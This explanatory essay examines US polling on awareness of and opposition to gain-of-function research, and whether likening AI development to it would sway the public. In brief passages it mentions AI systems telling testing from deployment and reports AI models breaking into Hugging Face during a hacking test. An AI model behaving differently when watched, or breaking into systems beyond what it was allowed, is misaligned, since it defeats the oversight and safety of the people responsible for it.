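# Public awareness and opinion of gain-of-function research, and what they imply for calling AI development by that name

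## What gain-of-function research is and how the phrase reached AI

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. In public debate the phrase nearly always refers only to experiments that make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. It entered American policy arguments in 2011, became a political weapon during the COVID-19 pandemic, and since July 2026 has named a kind of research that US federal agencies may not fund. Meanwhile, people who worry about advanced AI began to borrow it. They think companies training ever more capable AI systems resemble the virologists, because both make something more dangerous than what existed before and trust the lab to contain it. Whether that comparison persuades anyone depends a good deal on what the public thinks of gain-of-function research.

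### A broad meaning and a narrow one

The broad meaning comes from genetics. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, applies the term to any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations happen all the time in nature, and scientists also induce them. By this definition, a bacterium altered to produce insulin has gained a function. The American Society for Microbiology, which also defines the term broadly, says the technique has helped vaccine and cancer research. It calls the experiments that raise safety concerns "an extremely small subset" of the field, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

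Policymakers use the narrow meaning, which covers only work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Defenders argue that viruses will mutate anyway, so studying the changes early helps people prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics answer that researchers could learn as much from safer methods, such as computer modelling, and that a single accident or theft could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

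Dual-use research of concern is a related official term for life-science research that is meant to do good but could also cause serious harm through accident or misuse. It overlaps only partly with gain-of-function research. Engineering bacteria to make insulin is gain-of-function research in the broad sense but raises no such concern. A study that adds no trait to any organism can still be dual-use research of concern if the knowledge it makes public is dangerous.

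Specialists mostly agree about the extremes but disagree about where the narrow category ends. They can't define it by a scientist's intentions, because an experiment can make a virus more dangerous by accident, or by results, because a funder has to decide before there are any. Calling a virus "enhanced" also requires a baseline to compare it with. The most contested case is a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded through a nonprofit called EcoHealth Alliance. Researchers there altered a bat coronavirus, and the result could infect human cells. Critics hold that this was plainly gain-of-function work and that federal restrictions should have applied to it. Others reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had enhanced nothing. NIH reportedly took the second view.

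In 2024, federal officials wrote a policy that used the term "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because "gain of function" was too vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Congressional Research Service worried that the number of competing terms could itself confuse people about what the government funds and what its rules cover. A pollster who asks about "gain-of-function research" is therefore using a label that specialists have already tried to replace.

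### From bird flu to a funding ban

The public learned the phrase through bird flu research. In 2011 it was applied to two NIH-funded projects on how the H5N1 strain might spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had an estimated fatality rate of about 60% in people, but nearly everyone infected had caught it from an animal. Critics feared that a modified strain could escape, and that publishing the results would help someone copy the work.

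A series of unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories followed. In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused federal funding for selected gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS. The pause was small by later standards, with the NIH institute for infectious diseases sending 18 letters to 14 institutions. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

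COVID-19 made a dispute among specialists partisan. The lab-leak theory, the view that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, made NIH's grant there look like possible evidence. At Senate hearings in May and July 2021, Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, accused Anthony Fauci of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci, who ran the infectious disease institute and was the best-known official in the government's pandemic response, denied it. Much of their disagreement was over definitions, because Paul used a broad one and Fauci relied on the narrower test that NIH staff had applied to the grant. Viewers could easily have missed this and thought the argument was about who had caused the pandemic. Paul later repeatedly introduced bills for independent oversight of this kind of funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research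 ‘effective immediately’*. The origin of the virus stayed in dispute. In December 2024 a House subcommittee's majority concluded that a laboratory accident was likely, while its minority members held that a natural origin was still plausible.

The 2024 policy and its new vocabulary never took effect. The policy was due to start on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order telling OSTP to revise or replace it. The order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), brought back the old phrase as "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as work that could cause significant harm to society and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as making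 an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. The order ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern such as China, and suspended funding for it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), linked the order to Wuhan and described a laboratory accident as the likely cause of COVID-19.

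Some campaigners against the research were disappointed because they had also wanted an immediate domestic ban. In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments (Reason, 2025). The replacement policy was due within 120 days of the order, by early September 2025, but arrived more than ten months late.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. OSTP dated the policy July 20, 2026, and the health department, HHS, announced it on July 28. The new definition keeps the seven outcomes, widens some of them, and also covers work with a "substantial risk" of producing one. Agencies can still fund a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, if an independent review body finds that it falls short of the prohibited kind. Work that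 NIH had already paused stays paused until the agency writes its own rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set a 120-day deadline for those rules.

The policy bans federal funding for the dangerous part of gain-of-function research, though people often call it a ban on the research itself. According to its text, stopping all such work in the United States would take further legislation, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens happens in the private sector. The new wording also did not settle the old dispute over the boundary. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.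 The microbiologists' society objected that the policy's categories are broad enough to hamper the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The 2026 policy treats AI as a tool for biology. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a country or institution of concern. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration had not banned the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. The idea that building AI is itself a kind of gain-of-function research came from outside the policy.

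### The phrase moves to AI

One early use of the phrase for AI is a question on an online forum about the risks of advanced AI, titled *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* The poster, who admitted to being "fairly confused", proposed a distinction between AI "capabilities" and "gain of function". Capabilities are abilities people want a system to have, such as recognising a cat in a picture or finding a cure for cancer. Gain of function would mean abilities that "no sane person wants", such as a system knowing whether it is still in testing or out in the real world. The poster granted that the two lie on a spectrum.

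A puzzle about safety research followed. Testing a detector for AI systems that are acquiring the means to overpower people requires building a system with at least some of those means. If that is forbidden, the detector's first test comes when the danger is real. Virologists who defend gain-of-function work make much the same argument about vaccines. In the replies, people disagreed about where to draw the line, as biologists had. One person wanted to follow biology and list the particular functions that are dangerous to develop, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Another thought that all technology amounts to gain-of-function research on matter, so the only question is how dangerous the new function is.

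*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the phrase in the same restricted way, for research that deliberately brings out an AI system's destructive abilities to study them. It says such work can be informative but might uncover abilities far worse than expected, and so may be prudent only with strict safety procedures and oversight, as with viruses. Another forum post, *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, uses the phrase literally, for virology. It suggests that campaigners who got the world to ban gain-of-function research would learn skills they could use to get dangerous AI banned. The poster had heard only vague talk of such plans, and vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity people preferred easier routes.

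In 2026 the comparison reached a general audience. On August 30, soon after Fauci had appeared before Congress again, the Washington Examiner published *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), an opinion piece by Joe Borelli, a consultant and former Republican leader in the New York City Council. The forum posters had compared one risky part of AI development to gain-of-function research, but Borelli compared all of it. He argued that programmers are pushing a technology forward with little idea where it will lead, much as an "expert class" did with viruses. He thinks AI has already had its own "lab leaks". His main example is a July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

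He asks for milder measures than the comparison might suggest. He wants the law to make companies report harmful AI incidents, and he wants an existing executive order on AI cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally. Eventually he wants "speed limits" and "brakes" on development, along with an agreement that binds China too. He praises the July policy (he calls it an executive order, though it was an OSTP policy carrying out the 2025 order) but says that the United States should not, "under any circumstance", take so extreme an approach to AI. He uses the phrase sympathetically and still rejects a ban, so the phrase may not build support for one even among readers who accept the comparison.

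Others have drawn different conclusions from the comparison. In *Regulate or die!* (2026), the medical writer Mark Honigsbaum wrote that that September's warnings about superintelligent AI reminded him of the gain-of-function debate, and asked whether the prophecies of doom were overblown. To someone who thinks the fears about virology were exaggerated, the comparison could make the AI warnings sound exaggerated too. The virologist Angela Rasmussen objects to the comparison as a slight on her field. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she points out that virologists work under institutional, local and federal rules and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. She argues that the AI companies are the ones with a containment problem.

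### The argument in five premises

Borelli takes it for granted that his readers know what gain-of-function research is and dislike it. For readers of a conservative paper that may be a safe bet. As an argument about the public at large, the case for calling AI development by that name needs all of the following:

1. People know the phrase.
2. They oppose the research it names.
3. The opposition is broad, so that it isn't confined to one party or to the people who followed the Wuhan story closely.
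4. The opposition is stable. It lasts from year to year, and it survives hearing the other side.
5. The opposition carries over. When someone likens AI development to gain-of-function research, listeners come to see AI in the same light, and they want stricter regulation than they wanted before.

If the first premise fails, a speaker can explain the term, but then the explanation persuades people and the phrase adds little. If the third fails, the comparison may win over one group but annoy another. The fifth combines a claim about feelings with one about policy, and the first could be true even if the second is false, because people might grow more uneasy about AI without wanting more regulation than before.

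## How many people recognise the phrase

In May 2026, 38% of likely voters in the United States said they were familiar with gain-of-function research. This seems to be the only national poll figure on whether people recognise the phrase, and it is probably too high for the public as a whole.

Knowing a phrase can mean at least four things. People may only have heard it. They may say they are familiar with it, which is an untested self-assessment. They may have followed news in which it came up, perhaps because they cared about Fauci or China rather than virology. Or they may be able to explain what it means. Pollsters have asked about familiarity and about following the news, but no national poll seems to have tested whether people can explain the phrase.

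How much listeners need to know about gain-of-function research depends on why a speaker compares it to AI development. A voter who has only heard the phrase from an angry senator may dislike it without being able to define it, and that is enough for an advocate who just wants to turn that hostility against AI development. But a listener who doesn't know what the virologists were doing needs an explanation before they can follow the comparison as an argument.

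### The May 2026 poll

The 38% comes from Rasmussen Reports, an American polling company founded by Scott Rasmussen. It surveyed 1,060 likely voters by phone and online from 10 to 12 May, and began by asking how familiar they were with "gain of function" virus research. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026), 15% were very familiar with it and 23% somewhat familiar, which together make up the 38%. Another 26% were not very familiar, 29% were not at all familiar and 8% were not sure.

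This was a fairly neutral poll question. Respondents got a definition of the phrase only in the next question, and the questions about a COVID cover-up and vaccine deaths came later still. The wording did include one hint, the word "virus".

Someone who answers "not very familiar" has probably heard the phrase, though the answer can also be a polite way of saying no. The share of likely voters who have heard it is 64% if everyone who gave that answer has, and 38% if none of them have.

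Likely voters also differ from the public. Rasmussen Reports identifies them by asking about past voting, interest in the current campaign and intention to vote, which removes many of the people who pay least attention to politics. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2303198* (2023), a survey of 2,200 adults, 39% of people who had not voted in 2022 had heard a lot or some about the World Health Organization's report on the origins of COVID-19, compared with 63% of Democratic voters and 55% of Republican voters. If gain-of-function research follows the same pattern, about a quarter of non-voters would call themselves familiar with it, and the figure for all adults would be in the low or middle thirties. These figures are only a rough guess, but it is hard to doubt that fewer adults than likely voters would say they are familiar with it. For the same reason, the method in *How Our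 Polling Averages Work* gives likely-voter polls the least weight when the aim is to measure the views of all Americans.

Rasmussen Reports has a reputation for leaning Republican. The election forecaster Nate Silver wrote in *Polling averages shouldn't be political litmus tests* that its results had leaned strongly that way for years. He still rated its accuracy as about average, because other pollsters had understated Republican support in several elections. He also disliked its leading questions about the 2020 and 2022 elections. FiveThirtyEight, the polling site Silver founded but had left by then, dropped the company from its averages in March 2024, as The Washington Post reported in *538 drops Rasmussen Reports from its analysis*.

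*Note about Rasmussen* reports that Silver checked 105 polls from the 2010 races for senator and governor and found that they missed the result by 5.8 points on average and favoured Republicans by 3.9. Later estimates of this lean are smaller. Media Bias Fact Check's *Rasmussen Reports*, which draws on the ratings at Silver's present site, puts it at 1.35 points, and All Polls USA's *Polls from Rasmussen Reports* puts it at 1.1 points across eight US House elections.

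A lean of that kind would barely change the 38%. In Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026), 50% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats call themselves familiar with the research, so a sample with too many Republicans would push the total up. But Republicans made up 33% of this sample, and if their true share of likely voters were as low as 28%, the corrected total would be only about one point lower.

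### People who claim to know more than they do

A bigger problem is that some people say they know things they have never come across, which survey researchers call over-claiming. Some want to look informed, some confuse the thing with something similar, and some tick boxes just to finish the survey. Researchers can check for over-claiming by asking about something that doesn't exist.

*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 168 experts in 47 countries, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and asked which of eight studies and reports on the subject they were familiar with. One was a paper the researchers had invented, with a plausible title and the name of a real journal. A third of the experts said they knew it, while 22% said they knew a real and much-discussed 2018 grant proposal that involved the Wuhan Institute of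 Virology.

In *Specialist Opinion*, an essay for a group that campaigns against risky virus research, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson treated this as an embarrassment for the experts. A kinder reading is that scientists see many papers with titles like that and some honestly misremembered. But voters can misremember too, and "gain of function" is the sort of phrase people might feel they have heard somewhere.

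Rasmussen Reports did not ask about an invented term, so nobody knows how many of its 38% were over-claiming. If *t* is the share of voters who really are familiar with the research, and *o* is the share of the rest who say they are, the poll measures *t* + *o*(1 − *t*). If *o* is 10%, a measured 38% would mean that 31% are really familiar. If *o* is 33%, as it was for the invented paper, only 7% are.

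A rate of 33% is probably too high for voters. The experts were looking at a list of work in their own field, which they may have felt they ought to have read. Voters could choose "not very familiar" or "not at all familiar", and more than half did, so most evidently didn't mind admitting that they knew little about virology.

Rasmussen Reports' *Crosstabs* (2026) break the results down by group, and one figure is odd. Among voters who attended high school but did not graduate, 55% said they were familiar with gain-of-function research, compared with 38% of college graduates and 47% of people who had been to graduate school. It seems unlikely that the least educated voters know the most about a term from virology. They are probably only a few dozen people in a poll this size, though, so chance could account for much of the gap. Familiarity rises with education from high school graduates upwards,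 as one would expect.

The Fauci question is also a reason for caution. After reading a one-sentence definition of gain-of-function research, voters were asked whether Fauci had told the truth about government funding for it. Of those who had just said they were not at all familiar with the research, 65% answered yes or no and 35% said they weren't sure. They may have been giving their opinion of Fauci, whom they did know. Either way, anyone interpreting a poll on whether to ban the research has to allow for answers from people who know nothing about it.

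People can also understate what they know. Someone who understands that the research involves making viruses more dangerous may still answer "not very familiar" because they couldn't describe an experiment. Many people are modest in this way about technical subjects. When KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked whether vaccines that use mRNA technology, as many COVID-19 vaccines do, are generally safe, about half of adults (52%) said they didn't know enough to say. Under-claiming may cancel some of the over-claiming, but there is no way to tell how much without a test of knowledge.

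A reader who commented on Wain-Hobson's essay had been helping to poll people in public places and reported that 15% had heard the phrase. The reader didn't say who was polled or how many answered, so the figure is anecdotal. The reader advised scientists to replace the phrase with "create a pandemic virus" when talking to the public.

### Has recognition fallen since 2021?

The public seemed to be paying much more attention five years earlier. Rasmussen Reports' *Only 40% of Voters Think Dr. Fauci Told the Truth* (2021) found that in June 2021, 61% of likely voters had followed recent news about gain-of-function research at least somewhat closely, including 39% who had followed it very closely. Compared with the 38% who called themselves familiar with it in 2026, these figures suggest that the public is forgetting the phrase.

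The two questions are too different to show this. Rasmussen Reports asked how closely people had followed news reports on US government funding for the research (*Questions*, 2021). Anyone who had watched Rand Paul and Fauci argue on television could truthfully answer "somewhat closely" without having learned what they were arguing about. People also like to say that they follow the news. And Rasmussen Reports asked within a month of the first of those arguments, whereas familiarity can last after the headlines stop. A voter could easily have said in the same week that they had followed the news about the research but were not very familiar with it.

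Awareness may well have faded all the same. It can fade quickly even when the subject is still in the news. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Public Concern about Threats to Public Health and Science Remains Modest* reports on two surveys of American adults about six months apart. The share who had heard about the government's termination of grants fell from 70% to 55%, and between 15% and 20% didn't know whether they had heard. No pollster has asked the same question twice about gain-of-function research, which would be necessary to find a similar trend.

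Over a longer period, the phrase has almost certainly become better known. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the public knew little of it before COVID-19. In a 2017 survey, only 23% of respondents were aware of the wider category, dual-use research. The phrase may also have become better known since the May 2026 poll, which ended the day before a CIA whistleblower testified that Fauci had improperly influenced intelligence analyses of the pandemic's origin. The federal funding ban followed in July, and Fauci was back before Congress in August. Each event exposed the phrase to people who might have missed it before, though the experience of 2021 suggests that many of them would have been following Fauci.

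### The story is better known than the phrase

Many more people have heard of the lab-leak theory, which made the phrase famous. In Morning Consult's poll of 31 March to 2 April 2023, 28% of adults had heard a lot about the theory, 41% had heard some, 16% had heard "not much" and 15% had heard nothing at all. In total, 69% had heard a lot or some about it, compared with 57% for the theory that the virus moved naturally from animals to people.

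Part of this gap comes from the questions. Morning Consult asked what people had heard, which is a lower bar than familiarity, and it described the theory in ordinary words. It also asked a few weeks after The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Energy Department had judged, with "low confidence", that a laboratory leak was likely. But a looser count of the Rasmussen Reports answers doesn't close the gap. Counting everyone who chose "not very familiar" as having heard of gain-of-function research brings the total to 64%. The equivalent for the laboratory theory, including those who had heard "not much", is 85%. Morning Consult also surveyed all adults, who probably know less about such things than likely voters do.

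The story has also spread more evenly across the parties. Among Republicans, 75% had heard a lot or some about it, compared with 69% of Democrats. That gap is six points, while the gap in familiarity with the phrase is twenty.

Other pollsters have also mostly asked about the pandemic's origins. America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* reports a YouGov poll in which 66% of Americans thought the virus definitely or probably came from a Chinese laboratory. Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* reports another YouGov poll, for The Economist, in which 60% put little or no trust in the government's statements on how the pandemic began. Respondents didn't need to know the phrase to answer either question. Neither YouGov nor the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which regularly polls Americans on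 health, appears to have asked whether people recognise it.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, argued that such widespread belief in a leak makes Americans more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research. That may be true, but only if people connect the leak with such research. They don't have to, because a laboratory can leak a virus that its staff collected from a bat cave and never altered. Someone who believes this happened in Wuhan thinks laboratories are careless, but may have no view about scientists making viruses more dangerous.

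A person who took only a lesson about carelessness from Wuhan might want AI companies to guard their systems better. To conclude that the companies shouldn't build some systems at all, that person would also have to believe that the virologists were wrong to make what they made. The phrase "gain of function" refers to that work rather than to the carelessness.

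## How many people want the research banned

No national pollster seems to have asked whether gain-of-function research should be banned, so the number of people who want a ban is unknown. The closest polls are about whether the government should pay for the research, whether it should stop, or whether it should be restricted. In three of these, from 2021 and 2025, about a third of respondents gave the answer less favorable to the research. In another, which campaigners against the research have quoted, 55% did.

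Averaging these numbers would make little sense, because the pollsters asked about different things. Many respondents had probably never thought about the subject, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster worded the question.

### Four positions that pass for opposition

A person who is "against gain-of-function research" could hold any of four positions. They may want a legal ban, which would apply to private companies too. They may want the government to stop funding the research, which would leave private laboratories free to carry on. They may want the research to continue under stricter oversight. Or they may distrust the officials involved, especially Fauci, and have no opinion about what virologists should do.

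Anyone who wants a legal ban presumably wants government funding to end too, but many people object to spending tax money on things they would never make illegal. People who distrust officials can hold any view of the research. A voter might think Fauci lied and still want the government to fund the work under someone more honest.

Public debate blurs these differences. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote of recent efforts to "restrict or ban" gain-of-function work when it was describing limits on federal agencies. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the July 2026 policy would lead to a "ban on swaths of research", although the policy governs federal money. Justin Goodman and Baden-Mayer, who work for two campaign groups, were more exact in *Time to Defund Gain-of-Function Research* (2021), where they urged Congress to pass a bill that would have halted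 federal funding for five years.

More people distrusted Fauci than opposed government funding of gain-of-function research. In a June 2021 Rasmussen Reports poll, 46% of likely voters didn't believe he had told the truth about that funding, and 31% said the government should not provide it. Of those who opposed the funding, 84% also disbelieved Fauci. This overlap was about 26% of all likely voters. The other 20% or so who disbelieved him either supported the funding or weren't sure.

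By October 2021, 49% of voters disbelieved Fauci and 46% wanted him to resign, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Fire Fauci?*. Neither number measures opposition to gain-of-function research, though an advocate could present either as evidence of it. A voter who wants Fauci to resign may be happy for his successor to approve the same grants.

### Two polls in one month

Voters seemed evenly divided in early June 2021 and strongly in favour of the research by the end of the month.

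On 6 and 7 June, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters, "Should the U.S. government be funding gain-of-function virus research?" Of these, 34% said yes, 31% said no and 35% weren't sure. It gives the sample as 1,000 in its article and as 930 on its page of questions, but the margin of error is about three points for both sample sizes, so the result is a tie.

On 29 and 30 June the polling company HarrisX surveyed 950 registered voters online for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. Schulte's *Poll* reports that 67% preferred that medical researchers continue working with viruses to find cures, "even if they might create more deadly mutations". The other 33% thought this research should stop, even if that might slow vaccines and cures. The Hill said in its headline that a majority of voters supported gain-of-function research.

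Public opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in three weeks. The difference between the questions can explain why twice as many people were in favour. The samples also differed slightly, since registered voters include some people who rarely vote, but that can't explain so large a gap.

The promise of cures probably mattered a great deal. HarrisX presented the work as medical research and mentioned cures in both answer options. Americans like medical research much more than science in general. In a later survey by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, 57% wanted more money for medical research and 10% wanted less, compared with 42% and 16% for scientific research.

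HarrisX also gave a mild account of the danger. As Schulte reports it, the choice mentioned "more deadly mutations" but not a virus escaping from a laboratory or starting a pandemic, which critics of the research fear. And "work with viruses" covers nearly all of virology, including ordinary vaccine development. Some of the 67% may have been defending vaccine research and might have opposed an experiment that makes bird flu spread through the air. The Hill's headline therefore overstates the poll's result.

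The published HarrisX result also had no "not sure" figure. The 67% and 33% add up to 100%, so either HarrisX offered only two answers or The Hill left out the people who chose neither. In the Rasmussen Reports poll, 35% weren't sure. If they had been forced to choose and had split in the same proportions as everyone else, the result would have been about 52% for funding and 48% against. On that assumption, the missing option accounts for 18 points of the 33-point difference in support, and the other 15 points come from something else, most likely the cures.

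But the share who took the hostile side was nearly the same in both polls, at 31% and 33%, and was also similar among Republicans. Mentioning cures, as HarrisX did, seems to have won over nearly all the undecided but not the opponents. This is only a guess, because the two companies interviewed different people and one of them asked about government money. If it is right, opponents were a steady minority and the apparent landslide in favour came from people with no firm view.

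HarrisX also described the research, whereas Rasmussen Reports used its name without defining it. Voters who had never heard of gain-of-function research could learn from the Rasmussen Reports question only that it involved viruses and public money, so "not sure" was a sensible answer. Voters who recognised the name may have thought of Wuhan or of Rand Paul shouting at Fauci, associations that a description without the name leaves out.

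No majority opposed the research in the poll that tested the phrase "gain-of-function research", which matters to anyone hoping to use the phrase against AI companies. When people hear a description of the research instead, their reaction depends on who describes it, and a defender can bring up cures. AI companies can do the same, since they also promise medical breakthroughs.

### A poll with a different answer

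Goodman and Baden-Mayer reported a poll much more favorable to their side, in which 55% of 1,000 voters surveyed by Lincoln Park Strategies in April 2021 wanted to "defund" gain-of-function research. Support for defunding was as high among Democrats, at 60%, as among Republicans. Two months later, only 16% of Democrats told Rasmussen Reports that the government should not fund the research.

Some of that change could be real. Paul and Fauci clashed over gain-of-function funding at a Senate hearing in May, between the two polls, and Democrats who had no view in April may have sided with Fauci afterwards. But a fall of 44 points in two months would be very unusual, and the wording of the question probably explains much of it. Goodman and Baden-Mayer don't quote it, so there is no way to check.

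Another question from the same pollster gives a reason for suspicion. Goodman's group, the White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against taxpayer-funded animal experiments, commissioned a poll from Lincoln Park Strategies in September 2021. Townhall's *Poll* printed the question in full. Respondents first read that scientists who had sent tax dollars to Wuhan for "dangerous coronavirus experiments" had refused to answer questions from Congress, and that experts said subpoenas were needed. They were then asked whether Congress should subpoena the scientists. Unsurprisingly, 75% of Republicans, 75% of Democrats and 60% of independents said it should.

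Few people would say no after an introduction like that. If the April question had a similar one, the 55% shows how voters respond to a campaigner's case when nobody gives the other side. A campaigner could use that to judge the effect of a good speech, but it would be weak evidence of what voters thought beforehand. The September question was about whether scientists should testify, so its result is not evidence that voters wanted to stop the research.

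### Opinions about laws that don't exist

Political scientists have long known that people will answer poll questions about things they know nothing about. They call such an answer a non-attitude, because the person had no opinion before the pollster asked.

In the best-known demonstration, George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked people around 1980 whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine story that featured the experiment. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions" and thought social pressure produced them.

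The share of people who want the research banned depends on how easy a poll makes it to say "I don't know." Sturgis and Smith (2010) recount in *Fictitious issues revisited* that when researchers offered people the chance to say they had no opinion before asking about a law, only about one in ten gave an opinion. The June 2021 polls fit this pattern. A third of voters said they weren't sure when Rasmussen Reports gave them that option, while HarrisX's published result included no one who was unsure.

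Philip Converse, who introduced the idea of non-attitudes in the 1960s, thought that many people answered more or less at random, as if tossing a coin. If he were right, their answers would only pull a result towards an even split, without favouring either side.

Later researchers found that people guess what an unfamiliar law is about and then answer according to their politics, which makes polls on gain-of-function research harder to interpret. Sturgis and Smith tested this in Britain in 2006 with two invented bills. About 15% of people gave an opinion on a "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on an "Agricultural Trade Bill". Both shares were lower than in America, perhaps because respondents could choose "neither support nor oppose", which up to a quarter of them did. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the agricultural bill. Sturgis and Smith suspect that they took it to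 be about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news then.

A party's endorsement makes the effect stronger. YouGov later asked people in Britain about Bishop's invented act, as Jonathan Jones described in The Spectator, a magazine. Labour voters were evenly divided on repealing it, with 12% in favour and 11% against. When YouGov told them that the Conservatives wanted repeal, opposition rose to 24%. When it told them that Labour wanted repeal, 19% were in favour and only 4% against. In a similar American survey, 39% of Republicans opposed repeal after YouGov told them that Barack Obama supported it.

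Gain-of-function research is real, and some voters know a lot about it, but those who don't may judge it by their opinion of Fauci, as people did with Obama in YouGov's experiment. In a June 2021 Rasmussen Reports poll, 69% of voters who wanted the government to fund the research believed Fauci had told the truth, while 84% of those opposed believed he hadn't. Some voters may have turned against Fauci because they thought the research was reckless, and others may have turned against the research because they already disliked him after a year of arguments over masks and lockdowns. The poll asked about funding before it asked about Fauci, so it didn't prompt them to think of him, but he had been in the news a lot that week.

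Sturgis and Smith also found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the invented bills, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Interest had a bigger effect when the interviewer asked about it first, probably because people who had just claimed to be interested felt they ought to have a view. This could have inflated the number of opinions in the Rasmussen Reports poll. Likely voters are more interested in politics than most people, and the company had just asked them how closely they were following news about the research. Those who answered "somewhat closely" might then have been reluctant to say "not sure".

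A respondent with no prior opinion of gain-of-function research can still form a reasonable one if the pollster explains the research fairly, as a juror can during a trial. But an opinion formed from one sentence can change with the next, so such polls are a poor guide to what voters will think after a public argument.

### Later polls

YouGov came closest to asking about a ban. From 7 to 9 May 2025, just after Trump signed his executive order, it asked 1,140 adult citizens whether they supported "restricting gain of function research on pathogens and toxins" that could make them more harmful. According to YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), 34% supported restrictions, 43% opposed them and 22% weren't sure.

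More people strongly opposed restricting the research (27%) than strongly favoured restricting it (21%), even though YouGov's question mentioned the danger and a restriction is a milder demand than a ban. This is evidence against the view that the public is hostile to the research.

The poll may understate the hostility to the research, though. The question was one of 20, most of them about the Trump administration's recent actions and proposals, such as reopening the prison on Alcatraz and ending the Energy Star labels on efficient appliances. More people opposed than supported 17 of the 20. Someone who disliked the administration could easily have ticked "oppose" all the way down the list, and 64% of Kamala Harris voters opposed the restrictions. The wording was also confusing. Respondents who disliked the research had to support restricting it, and some who read quickly may have ticked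 "oppose" because they opposed the research.

Even on that list, restricting gain-of-function research was more popular than cutting science funding in general. Only 23% supported cutting funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much basic research in the United States, and 60% opposed it. Either the phrase or the mention of harm seems to have put off some people who would otherwise defend science.

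Non-attitudes were probably common here too. 78% of respondents took a side, but a year later only 38% of likely voters told Rasmussen Reports that they were familiar with the research. If familiarity was about the same in 2025, at least half of the people with an opinion on restricting the research would not have called themselves familiar with it, even if every familiar person took a side.

The 34% is close to the 31% and 33% of June 2021, but the three figures are for ending government funding, stopping research that seeks cures, and imposing unspecified restrictions. The similar shares may come from people who want different things, so they don't show that a third of Americans have rejected gain-of-function research all along.

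Other pollsters returned to the pandemic repeatedly and mostly asked who was to blame. In December 2022, Scott Rasmussen's company RMG Research asked registered voters whether officials had tried to cover up a possible laboratory origin, and 60% thought a cover-up likely (America's New Majority Project, 2022). In 2024 the figure was 61% (*Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for June 10, 2024*).

In September 2025 the same firm told respondents as fact that officials had "actively tried to cover up" the possibility, and asked only how serious an abuse of power this was. 56% called it very serious (Napolitan News Service, 2025). Respondents who doubted there had been a cover-up had no good way to say so. In May 2026, Rasmussen Reports found that 43% of likely voters still disbelieved Fauci, but it apparently didn't repeat its question about funding.

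All of this concerns distrust of officials. TIPP, Harvard CAPS/Harris and AP-NORC regularly poll Americans on national issues, but they don't appear to have asked about banning gain-of-function research either.

No representative poll supports the claim that Americans strongly favor a ban, though it could still be true. A pollster who asked about "creating viruses that could start a pandemic" might well find a majority for making it illegal, and one who mentioned vaccines might find a majority against. Advocates who say that the public has already rejected gain-of-function research, and should reject AI development for the same reason, therefore lack representative polling evidence for their premise.

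The missing question matters more for AI than for virology. The federal government pays for much of the work on dangerous pathogens, so cutting that funding does a lot to stop the research. Private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI, so a government would need a law to stop them. The polls on virology therefore measure support for cutting federal funding, which would have little effect on AI companies.

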